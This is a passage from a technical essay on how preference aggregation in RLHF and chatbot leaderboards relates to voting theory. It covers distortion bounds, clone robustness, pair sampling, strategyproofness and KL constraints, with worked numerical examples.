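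### Should majorities or intensities count?

*Balancing Democracy* (Nitzan and Nitzan) gives equal weight to two democratic principles, respect for majorities and respect for strong preferences, and defines a cost for violating each. When majority rule and Borda disagree about a pair of options, the cost of majority rule is the Borda winner's lead in points divided by its total points. The cost of Borda is the majority's lead in votes divided by the size of the majority. In the A, B, C example with 100 raters, B has 140 Borda points and A has 120, so the cost of majority rule is 20/140, or 14%. A beats B by 60 votes to 40, so the cost of Borda is 20/60, or 33%. The paper also finds that majority rule has a lower expected cost than Borda over possible electorates.

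The calculation measures intensity by Borda points, which depend only on rankings. Borda uses the number of alternatives that a person ranks between two others as a measure of how much the choice between those two matters to them. The 40% rank C between B and A, so each of them counts twice in the contest between A and B, for a total of 80 against the majority's 60. Counting them twice is a good guess if B is a good compromise, because the minority then cares ten times as much as the majority, but a bad one if B is a poor compromise, because the majority then cares more than four times as much as the minority. B leads by 20 points in both cases, so the 14% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

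The main argument for counting intensity is that a small convenience for many people shouldn't outweigh a serious loss for a few, as it does in the Pell Grant example. But measuring intensity requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and people can exaggerate. Majority rule avoids both problems because it uses only the direction of each person's preference. Nitzan and Nitzan note that people usually accept departures from majority rule when the alternatives lead to very different and irreversible outcomes. On that view, the majority could reasonably decide how long an answer about necklaces should be, but people with the most at stake should get more weight when advice determines whether a student can afford college.

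A language model also doesn't have to choose a single winner, because it can give different answers on different occasions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that when 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a fair model might produce that response 60% of the time and the other 40%. This keeps the model from ignoring the minority entirely, but it can lower average utility. In the divided population from the necklace example, suppose each person's preferred answer is worth 1 to them and the other answer 0. Always giving the short answer yields an average of 0.6, while the 60–40 mix yields 0.52.

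## How is the loss in average utility measured, and how large can it be?

Distortion measures the loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. In the poor-compromise case, Borda picks B, which averages 0.14, while A averages 0.6, so the ratio is about 4.3. In the good-compromise case, Borda picks the best response and has a ratio of 1, while majority rule picks A and has a ratio of 0.94/0.6, or about 1.6. Since the votes are the same in both cases, a method's distortion usually means the largest ratio any population could produce.

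### Why the loss has no limit when votes are noiseless

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced distortion in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, as a measure for elections among software agents. These agents usually have an exact utility for every candidate, but an election uses only their rankings. To calculate distortion, researchers assume that utilities exist and work out how much utility a rule could lose by using only rankings. Much of voting theory instead judges rules by axioms. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* explains that axioms seem necessary as long as nothing measures how good an alternative is. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) surveys the first 15 years of research on distortion.

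If utilities can take any values, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.001 and B at 0, while 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. The majority picks A, but B's average utility is about 960 times as high, and the ratio grows without limit as the majority's value for A approaches zero. According to *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016), every deterministic rule has this problem. Most early work therefore required each person's utilities to add up to 1, which rules out voters like the 51%, whose utilities add up to 0.001.

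Borda's distortion is infinite even with this requirement. Suppose A, B and C are each the favourite of a third of people, and everyone ranks D second. Each person values their favourite at 0.99, D at 0.01 and the other two at 0. If nobody makes mistakes, D beats each of the others by two to one, so it is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner. Yet D's average value is 0.01, while each of the others averages 0.33. The ratio between these averages grows without limit as D's value approaches 0, and the votes stay the same.

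Plurality, which counts only first choices, does better by this measure. With m alternatives, the plurality winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No alternative can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m². Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that no deterministic rule can make distortion grow more slowly than this. Plurality is an odd rule to recommend, because it ignores most of each ranking and lets similar candidates split the vote. Gölz and colleagues see such results as a major drawback of the classical framework.

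One response is to assume more about what people want. In metric distortion, people and alternatives are points in a shared space, and the distance between a person and an alternative measures how poorly it suits them. This makes constant bounds possible. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) gives 3 as a lower limit for deterministic rules, and researchers have since found a rule that reaches it. But the assumption is strong. Gölz and colleagues point out that it implies that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must also like y. For example, if anyone liked both blunt answers and jokes, everyone who liked blunt answers would have to like jokes too. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) warns that a rule chosen for its metric guarantee may have very high distortion where the assumption fails.

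### How mistakes reveal the strength of preferences

Gölz and colleagues don't restrict people's preferences, but they change the assumption about how people vote. Each person votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model, so they sometimes pick the response they find worse.

This changes the result in the example with A, B, C and D. Let β = log 99, or about 4.6, which means that people pick a response worth 0 over a response worth 1 1% of the time. Those who like A best pick it over D 99% of the time. The other two-thirds prefer D to A by only 0.01, so they pick D 51% of the time. D's win rate against A falls from 67% to 34%, and D now loses to all three rivals. People with weak preferences answer almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out, while those with strong preferences almost always pick the response they prefer. D would win again only if β were above about 110.

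Caragiannis and Procaccia had used a similar idea in a simpler setting. If each person votes for one alternative, choosing each with probability equal to its utility for them, then each alternative's expected number of votes equals its total utility, so with enough voters the alternative with the highest total utility wins.

Pairwise comparisons reflect average utility imperfectly because the logistic function is curved and underweights large utility gaps. If the function were a straight line, the Borda order would match the order of average utility. The loss therefore depends on how far the function departs from a straight line.

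### The model and the linearization lemma

Gölz and colleagues consider m alternatives for a single prompt. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 but needn't span the whole range, and everyone has the same β. The developer draws n users at random and asks each for d comparisons, drawing both alternatives in each pair from μ. The number of users grows without limit, but d can be as low as 1. A user's answers may depend on each other in any way.

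Let U(x) be the average utility of alternative x, and U(f) the expected average utility of whatever rule f selects. Then

distortion of f = the supremum, over all populations, of max_x U(x) / U(f)

The supremum is the smallest number that no population's ratio exceeds. Without a KL constraint, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner, so Borda's distortion is also RLHF's. (With a finite number of users, the guarantees include an error term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n and is larger if some alternatives rarely appear.)

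The linearization lemma converts win rates into average utilities by placing straight lines around the logistic curve. For z ≥ 0, the curve flattens out as z grows, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4. For z between −β and 0, it bends the other way and lies below the straight line that joins its points at −β and 0. With k = σ(β) − 1/2, that line has slope k/β. This gives

σ(z) − 1/2 ≤ z/4 for z ≥ 0, and σ(z) − 1/2 ≤ kz/β for −β ≤ z < 0

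Now set z = β(u(x) − u(y)) for one user, so that σ(z) is their chance of picking x. If the user prefers x, the bound is (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)), and if they prefer y, it is k(u(x) − u(y)). Since k is never more than β/4 and utilities are never negative, both bounds are at most (β/4)u(x) − k·u(y). Averaging over all users turns the left side into the pooled win rate p(x, y) minus one half:

p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·U(x) − k·U(y)

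Swapping x and y gives the matching lower bound:

p(x, y) − 1/2 ≥ k·U(x) − (β/4)·U(y)

The two coefficients differ because the curve is steeper at zero than it is on average between 0 and β. Their ratio is

F = (β/4) / k = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A straight line would give F = 1. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper bound can't be negative, so U(y) ≤ F·U(x). So with only two alternatives, the majority's choice is worse than the other by at most a factor of F.

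### How far Borda can fall short

Let w be the Borda winner, x* the alternative with the highest average utility, and U(μ) the average utility of a response drawn from μ. Averaging the lemma's bounds over opponents gives

Borda(w) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·U(w) − k·U(μ)

Borda(x*) − 1/2 ≥ k·U(x*) − (β/4)·U(μ)

Since w has the highest Borda score, the right-hand side for w must be at least as large as the right-hand side for x*. Rearranging and dividing by k gives

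U(x*) ≤ F·U(w) + (F − 1)·U(μ)

It remains to limit U(μ). Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so Borda scores average one half, and the winner's score can't be lower than that. The bound on Borda(w) then implies U(μ) ≤ F·U(w). Substituting this gives

U(x*) ≤ F·U(w) + (F − 1)·F·U(w) = F²·U(w)

So Borda's distortion is at most F², which grows like β²/4 for large β. This bound is finite and doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, unlike the classical bounds.

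Alipour and Goyal improve the bound to 2F. In essence, they compare both w and x* with an imaginary response that is worth 0 to everyone. Against any opponent y, the win rate of w exceeds that of the worthless response by at most (β/4)·U(w), while the win rate of x* exceeds it by at least k·(U(x*) − U(y)). The worthless response's own win rate cancels out, which leaves

U(x*) ≤ F·U(w) + U(μ)

Since U(μ) is at most F·U(w), the total is at most 2F·U(w). The factor 2F is smaller than F² once β is above about 3.8, and it is close to β when β is large.

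Borda can do almost this badly. Gölz and colleagues construct a population with three responses, a, b and c. Most people get a tiny utility from c and none from a or b, while a small group values b highly, so c narrowly beats b even though b is about F times as good on average. Response a only ties with b, although for large β it is nearly twice as good. Nearly every comparison is against b, so c's narrow win over b gives it the highest Borda score. The two factors, F and nearly 2, multiply to give a distortion of at least (1 − o(1))β, where o(1) vanishes as β grows.

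Switching from Borda to Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, doesn't improve the guarantee. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of 2F for Copeland and a lower bound that also approaches β. Their worst-case example is a cycle in which a nearly worthless response wins on a tie-break. Plurality does much worse than either rule here, although it looked best under the classical assumptions. At β = log 99, with at least 99 alternatives, its distortion can reach about 48, because many equally good responses can split the vote.

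### A loss that no rule can avoid

Even the best possible rule loses some average utility if each user gives only one comparison. Suppose again that β = log 99, and that about 2.3% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01.

When users compare response a with any other response, a's supporters pick it 99% of the time, 49 percentage points above an even split. Everyone else picks it 48.85% of the time, 1.15 points below. They outnumber the supporters by about 43 to 1, so the two effects cancel and a wins exactly half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other responses, so those tie with each other and every win rate is one half.

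But response a has an average utility of 0.0229 and each of the others 0.0098, so a is about 2.34 times as good. The supporters' utility gap is 100 times as large as everyone else's, but it moves their votes only about 43 times as far, and 100/43 is roughly 2.34.

The data in this case are fair coin flips, and they would look the same if a swapped roles with any other response. However many users the developer asks, no rule can do better than picking at random. Random picking gives a ratio of 1.40 with two responses, because half the picks are right, and 2.31 with 100. The ratio approaches F as the number of responses grows and the utility of 0.01 shrinks. Gölz and colleagues conclude that no rule can guarantee a distortion below F for large m, and they prove that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) matches this limit.

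The table gives the bounds for three values of β. The column for Borda's lower bound uses the exact formula of Gölz and colleagues, not the approximation for large β.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Every rule: at least F | Borda: at least | Borda: at most F² | Borda: at most 2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4.6 (log 99) | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
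| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The possible loss increases as people become more reliable. At β = 10, people rarely vote against even a moderate preference, so their votes contain less information about how strong it is. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 "quite reasonable" as a worst-case guarantee. At the same β, the worst case for RLHF without a KL constraint lies between 3.15 and 4.69. The 1% error rate behind these figures is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of real raters.

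The same bounds apply to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, as Chatbot Arena does. At β = log 99, some other model could be about three times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

### What changes when users answer more than once

With several comparisons per user, the lower bound of F no longer applies to every rule. Gölz and colleagues prove that it still applies to any rule that chooses a Condorcet loser (an alternative that loses every head-to-head vote) with probability at most 1/m. Borda and many other well-known rules satisfy this condition. Raising the other responses slightly above 0.01 turns response a into a Condorcet loser, so these rules mostly avoid it even though it is still the best on average.

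A rule that uses each user's answers together might still identify a. In the example, suppose every user compares a with the same rival three times and makes independent mistakes. About 13.6% of users would pick a all three times, and 13.1% would pick the rival all three times. The difference comes from a's committed supporters. Two comparisons per user would not be enough, because as many users would pick a both times as would pick the rival both times.

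Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats a developer needs to rank alternatives by average utility. If p is a particular user's chance of picking x over y on a particular task, that user's utility gap is

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) · Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

Here p^k is the chance that x wins k times in a row, so the developer can estimate each term by counting runs. With d answers, the sum stops after d terms, and the error from omitting the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the closest two alternatives differ by Δ in average utility, about log(1/Δ) repeats are enough to rank the alternatives correctly, up to a constant that depends on β. No method can work with fewer in the worst case, because two populations can produce the same pattern of d answers but have opposite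 rankings.

Aiyer and Shao also give a method that randomly varies how many times it repeats a comparison. In one set of simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average, though it sometimes needed more. The method requires users to vote repeatedly on the same pair for the same task, and existing data rarely contain such repeats. A Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024, for example, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The repeated answers must also be independent, because someone who remembers and repeats their earlier choice provides no new information about how strongly they feel.

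### How much depends on the assumptions

These bounds assume that mistakes are a sign of weak preferences, which is questionable. A rater may be unable to tell which of two medical answers is correct even though the difference matters greatly to them. Under the model, their near-random answers would imply that they hardly care.

Assuming the same β for everyone causes a related problem. Suppose 40% of raters prefer x by 0.5 and answer carefully, with β = 20, while 60% prefer y by 0.5 but are distracted, with β = 2. Then x wins 56% of comparisons, although y is better on average by 0.1. Assuming β = 20 for everyone would make the distracted raters' preference look only a tenth as strong as it is. Aiyer and Shao assume a shared β that the developer already knows. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which also aims to recover average utility, makes an equivalent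 assumption of a common β.

Average utility also requires a scale that means the same thing for everyone. In the example behind F, 97.7% of users get at most 0.01 from any response. If every user's favourite had to be worth 1, the other responses would be far better than response a on average, and the example would no longer work. Comparisons can't show whether such users really care so little or just have less experience of good answers.

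The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If we halve every utility in that example, add 0.5 and double β, everyone votes as before, but the averages become 0.511 and 0.505, so a is only 1% better. Alipour and Goyal raise a related objection: people in the model respond to differences in utility, but distortion measures ratios. If everyone values x at 0.05 and y at 0.001, x is 50 times as good but wins only 56% of comparisons at β = log 99. A high distortion can therefore mean a large loss, or a small loss in a population that gets little utility from any response.

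Distortion also describes the worst population, and a typical one may lose much less. In the poor-compromise case with noisy votes, Borda's ratio is 1 at β = 10 and 4.3 at β = 20, while the upper bounds are about 10 and 20. The ratio comes close to these bounds when a small group has intense preferences, a large group is almost indifferent and, in Borda's case, one response is nearly always the opponent. The proofs show that such populations are possible, but not how common they are.

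Average utility may be the wrong goal. In the example behind F, the response with the highest average utility gives 97.7% of users no utility. A utilitarian would accept this because each of those users gives up only 0.01, but someone who believes in majority rule would not. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right target. Gölz and colleagues reply that "high average utility is necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population, and they leave fairness to future work.

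The second half of that reply is easy to accept, since a response worth 0.9 to 90% of people and 0 to the rest averages 0.81 but gives a tenth of them nothing. Whether high average utility is necessary depends on what counts as high. A response worth 0.7 to everyone has a lower average, and choosing it over the first would mean a ratio of 1.16, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off could reasonably do so. A ratio of 3 or 4 is much harder to defend in this way if, as in the poor-compromise case, the chosen response does little for anyone.

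## Can the result change when nobody's preferences change?

A response's Borda score depends on people's preferences, which other responses it is compared with, how often it is compared with each, and whether raters answer honestly. Changing any of the last three can change the winner, as the votes on A, B and C show. As before, 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

### Adding a response that nobody ranks first

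If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and its fitted reward is 0.405 higher than B's. With equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.1, the trained policy produces A 98% of the time. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, reverses this result even though nobody changes their preference between A and B. B becomes the Borda winner by 0.7 to 0.6, and the policy produces B about 95% of the time and C almost never.

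This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in voting theory that the order of two alternatives should depend only on how people compare those two. Shirali and colleagues list such violations among the drawbacks of DPO. But C isn't entirely irrelevant, since its place in each person's ranking roughly hints at how much the choice between A and B matters to them. Adding C raises average utility if B is a good compromise and lowers it if B is a poor one. The developer doesn't know which is true, and usually includes C because the model happened to generate it, not for what it might reveal.

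### Showing C less often

The winner can also change if the menu stays the same but the comparison distribution μ changes. Counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie, A does 10 percentage points better than B when the opponent is A or B, and 40 points worse when the opponent is C. So A has the higher score whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the draws:

| Share of draws (A, B, C) | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Highest reward |
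|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 | Tie |
| One third each | 0.57 | 0.63 | B |

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same scores.

Even a tiny change in μ can change the result. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, but it beats the first only 50.2% of the time, so comparisons with the third can easily decide their order. If the first two are equally common, DPO ranks the second higher when the third makes up 2% of draws, and the first higher when the third makes up 4%.

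They found similar behaviour in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate how three political groups valued each of the four options, which ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When all opponents were equally common, the third option was the Borda winner, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting 20% of the probability in μ changed the winner. This evidence is limited because they selected the question. Respondents also chose one option instead of comparing pairs, so the estimated values depend on the model that turned choices into rewards.

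### Near-duplicates and how to discount them

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, which changes μ without anyone intending it. Suppose a pool contains five versions of A, five of B and two of C, all equally likely to appear. C makes up 17% of the pool, so A wins. Adding one more version of C raises its share to 23%, and B wins. Someone who wanted B to win could submit paraphrases of C.

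Voting theorists call such duplicates clones. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ. The two near-copies must also receive rewards within δ of each other. The definition assumes that the observed win rates match those of the population, because otherwise the extra data can provide real information.

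The standard fit fails this test even for exact copies. In the paper's counterexample, response a has the highest Borda score, but adding a copy of c puts b first. Response b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time, so the second c favors b over a. A developer could merge exact copies before training. Merging near-copies would require a cut-off, and rewards could jump when a response crossed it.

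Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight w and minimise

− Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y))

plus a penalty on squared rewards that uses the same weights. To find w, they represent possible responses as points in a space, for example by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture a text's features. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, responses at three corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they now have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and this difference disappears as the copy moves closer.

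Their Theorem 4.1 proves that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each person values similar responses similarly. The rewards still follow a Borda order, but each opponent now counts in proportion to its weight. In the A, B, C example, A would win if the versions of C covered less than a fifth of the space. The number of paraphrases matters much less, but the developer's choice of space and distance measure now helps determine the winner.

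The researchers tried this on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who placed different weights on food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art moved ahead after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this dataset to show the problem, and they note that it doesn't indicate how common near-duplicates are in practice.

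### When some pairs appear more often than others

So far, how often a pair appears has depended only on how common its two responses are. In real data, some pairs may appear much more often than their responses' frequencies would suggest. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that pair counts can reverse DPO's ranking of responses even if all raters agree.

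In their example, everyone values response 1 at 2, response 2 at 3 and response 3 at 1. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the opposite, so the policy can't make both more likely relative to response 3.

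If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO raises θ because response 1 usually wins. With λ = 1, θ ends close to 1. The policy then produces response 2, the best one, only 9% of the time, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If most comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, θ becomes negative and response 2 becomes the most likely. When the other two pairs are equally common, DPO wrongly ranks response 1 above response 2 once the pair 1–3 appears more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs.

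The cause here is the limited policy. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that DPO finds the closest fit the policy can express, weighting each pair's error by its count. A more flexible policy could fit every pair, and the counts would stop mattering. But when raters disagree, there may be no single reward that fits every pair, so the counts can matter however flexible the policy is.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a separate correction for each response during training. After AuxDPO training on general preference data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before either kind of training. This is a large gain, but the experiment didn't vary the pair counts, and the method assumes one true reward for everyone.

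### Why correlated pairs remove the limit on distortion

Gölz and colleagues show that if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, RLHF without a KL constraint has distortion of at most F², where F depends only on β. They also prove (Theorem 9) that if the draws can be correlated, there is no such limit, whatever β is.

Their proof uses three equally large groups and a chain of responses. Each new response is worth nothing to the group that valued the previous one most, while the other two groups each gain slightly less than half of what that group lost. Total utility therefore falls. But the logistic curve flattens out for large gaps, so the one large loss affects the vote less than the two smaller gains do together, and the new response narrowly wins. For β = log 99, the chain begins like this:

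| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| a₃ | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| a₄ | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

Now suppose raters almost always compare neighbours in the chain. The fitted reward can match these win rates by rising at every step, so RLHF picks the last response. As the chain gets longer, that response's average utility approaches zero and the distortion grows without limit. a₁ beats a₄ 56% of the time, so comparing distant responses would reveal the problem, but raters rarely see that pair.

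The decline slows as the utilities shrink. At this β, it takes roughly 250 responses to make the last one ten times worse than the first, and such a dataset is unlikely. A milder case could arise if a developer always compared a new model's responses with those of the model just before it. Each new model could win its comparison even though users would have preferred a much earlier one.

### What this means for chatbot leaderboards

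On a leaderboard, the alternatives are whole models. Users of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, see answers from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. Arena has released the code behind all its leaderboards, with an example that fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

Arena doesn't draw the two models in a battle independently. Its policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model, so Arena never pairs two unreleased models. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Arena typically samples public models uniformly, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". In a reply to critics, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them.

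Gölz and colleagues find such oversampling concerning because, under some correlated sampling schemes, the top-ranked model could be worse than another by an unlimited factor. But Arena's policy differs greatly from the chain in their proof, since public models face a wide range of opponents. A more realistic risk is that closely ranked models swap places.

The set of models also keeps changing, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new ones on October 22, 23 and 24, 2026. A new model gives older ones another opponent, which can reverse the order of two older models without any new votes between them. Arena also lets companies test several variants of a model before release. If the fit includes votes from those tests, the variants can act as clones.

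Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which is the range of places it could occupy given the confidence intervals of all the scores. The spread reflects uncertainty from the limited number of votes, but not how the ranking would change with different opponents. Weighting each battle inversely to how often its pair appears would correct for uneven sampling, as long as every pair meets sometimes, but the ranking would still depend on which models took part.

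### When raters misreport their preferences

When raters compare only A and B, nobody gains by lying, because a false answer can only help the response that the rater likes less. Once C is added, A's supporters can gain by claiming to prefer C to B. If all of them do so, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A wins. B's supporters can respond by claiming to rank C first. C's score then rises to 0.7 and B's falls to 0.2, so C gets the highest reward even though everyone actually prefers B to C.

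A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that some methods designed for diverse preferences are also not strategyproof. One of these methods estimates each rater's reward separately and maximises the total. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response a scores 0.5 on both, while b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, a wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the two opinions on warmth cancel out and b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25, the second loses 0.5, and average utility falls from 0.5 to 0.375. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can reduce average utility almost to zero.

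With k raters, any method that prevents all manipulation (a strategyproof method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case (Corollary 3.6). The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. With 40 raters, about as many as InstructGPT had, the limit is 1/40.

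Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim for approximate strategyproofness, with a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and works in three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from their own n comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, which gives a range of plausible medians.
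3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

The median limits how much anyone gains by exaggerating. If three raters give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the third could report 900 without changing the median of 2. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but with d features and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) if each rater's comparisons cover the range of possible policies well enough (Theorem 4.1). If all k raters are honest, the loss in average utility is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy (Theorem 4.2). The loss approaches zero if there are many raters and n grows faster than k²d. For 40 raters and 10 features, k²d is 16,000 comparisons per rater.

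These guarantees also require that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which is hard for text because features are often linked, such as detail and length. The developer must know who gave each answer, which standard preference records leave out. Finally, the proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more raters join, which may not happen if preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility but leaves the median student slightly worse off, so a median rule would omit the grant.

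Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and look for rules that are exactly strategyproof. One option is to vote separately on each pair of responses the model will have to choose between. Another is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a person's report matters only if they are chosen. In the A, B, C example, random dictatorship would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%. Average utility would be 0.74 if B is a good compromise and 0.42 if it is a poor one, compared with 0.94 and 0.14 for Borda with honest raters.

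## Does keeping the model close to its starting point make the loss worse?

A KL limit, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can make the worst-case loss from RLHF grow exponentially with β rather than roughly in proportion to it. This can happen only if the responses that raters compared differ enormously from those the reference policy produces.

### What a KL limit allows

Earlier bounds assumed that the trained policy could put all its probability on the Borda winner, which a KL limit may make impossible. A policy that always produces response x has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(x)) from the reference policy, so a limit of 1 allows this only if the reference policy already produces x at least 37% of the time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports an experiment on coffee ratings in which the reference policy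 served four coffees equally often and the limit was 0.5, so the trained policy could serve no coffee more than about 73% of the time.

A limit of 1 still lets a policy raise a rare response's probability from one in a million to about 9.5%. But a response that the reference policy never produces stays at zero, because training only reweights what the reference policy can already generate, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out.

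Keeping the model close to its starting point changes which errors in the fitted reward matter. If the fitted reward ranks the best response first, an unrestricted policy loses nothing, even if the other responses are ranked badly. A policy that can't reach the best response has to choose among the others, so their order matters too.

Gölz and colleagues therefore compare a method with the best policy under the same limit. If U(π) is the average utility of policy π and τ is the limit, then

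distortion of f = the supremum of [max U(π) over all π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ] / U(f)

The supremum now covers all reference policies and limits as well as all populations. Developers normally use a penalty λ instead of a fixed limit, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent, because the policy trained with a given λ is also optimal under a limit equal to its KL divergence from the reference policy.

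The ratio leaves out any loss caused by the limit itself. If the limit rules out an excellent response, the benchmark can't use that response either. Brodkey and colleagues count this loss separately from the loss caused by disagreement, and a developer needs both to know how well the model serves users.

### How the loss can become exponential

Theorem 6 of Gölz and colleagues shows how badly RLHF can do under a limit. Its population has a tiny minority that loves response b, while everyone else loves c and mildly likes a. At β = 10, the figures are:

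| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 0.045% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |
| Win rate against c | 0.035% | 0.050% | – |
| Share of reference policy | nearly 50% | nearly 50% | almost 0 |

The full proof uses at least 4e^β copies of c, about 88,000 at β = 10, and every response is drawn equally often, so raters almost always see c. Only about one comparison in 3.9 billion is then between a and b, and a would win that comparison 73% of the time.

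Both a and b lose nearly every comparison with c, so their Borda scores depend on how often they beat it. The minority picks b over c almost every time, but chooses between a and c at random. The majority picks a over c slightly more often than b over c, but at β = 10 it does either so rarely that the difference is less than 0.01 percentage points. The minority's effect is larger, so b gets a higher reward than a.

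No single reward can match all three win rates, and the fitted reward is less accurate on the pair that raters hardly ever see. It predicts that a beats b only 42% of the time.

Without a KL limit, this mistake would be harmless, because RLHF would choose c, the best response on average. But the proof makes c so rare under the reference policy that no policy within the limit can produce it often. Moving from an even mix of a and b to either one alone gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, which is within the proof's limit of 1. RLHF therefore moves to b and averages 0.00045, while the best permitted policy moves to a and averages 0.1, a ratio of about 220. At the same β, Borda's distortion without a limit is at most 10.

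The size of the minority needs care, because the proof sketch in the main text gives it as Θ(e^β), which can't be right for a fraction of the population. The full proof uses 10/(10 + e^β), which is Θ(e^(−β)), so the sketch is missing a minus sign. With the correct size, the ratio of a's average utility to b's is

e^β / (10β)

This grows very quickly but starts low. At β = log 99, or about 4.6, it is 2.15, which is less than the loss of 2.34 that no rule can avoid. But the minority in the proof is larger than necessary. At this β, just over 3.3% is enough to put b ahead, and the ratio rises to about 6.4. That is worse than the maximum of 4.69 for Borda without a limit, but far below 220.

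### How extreme the mismatch has to be

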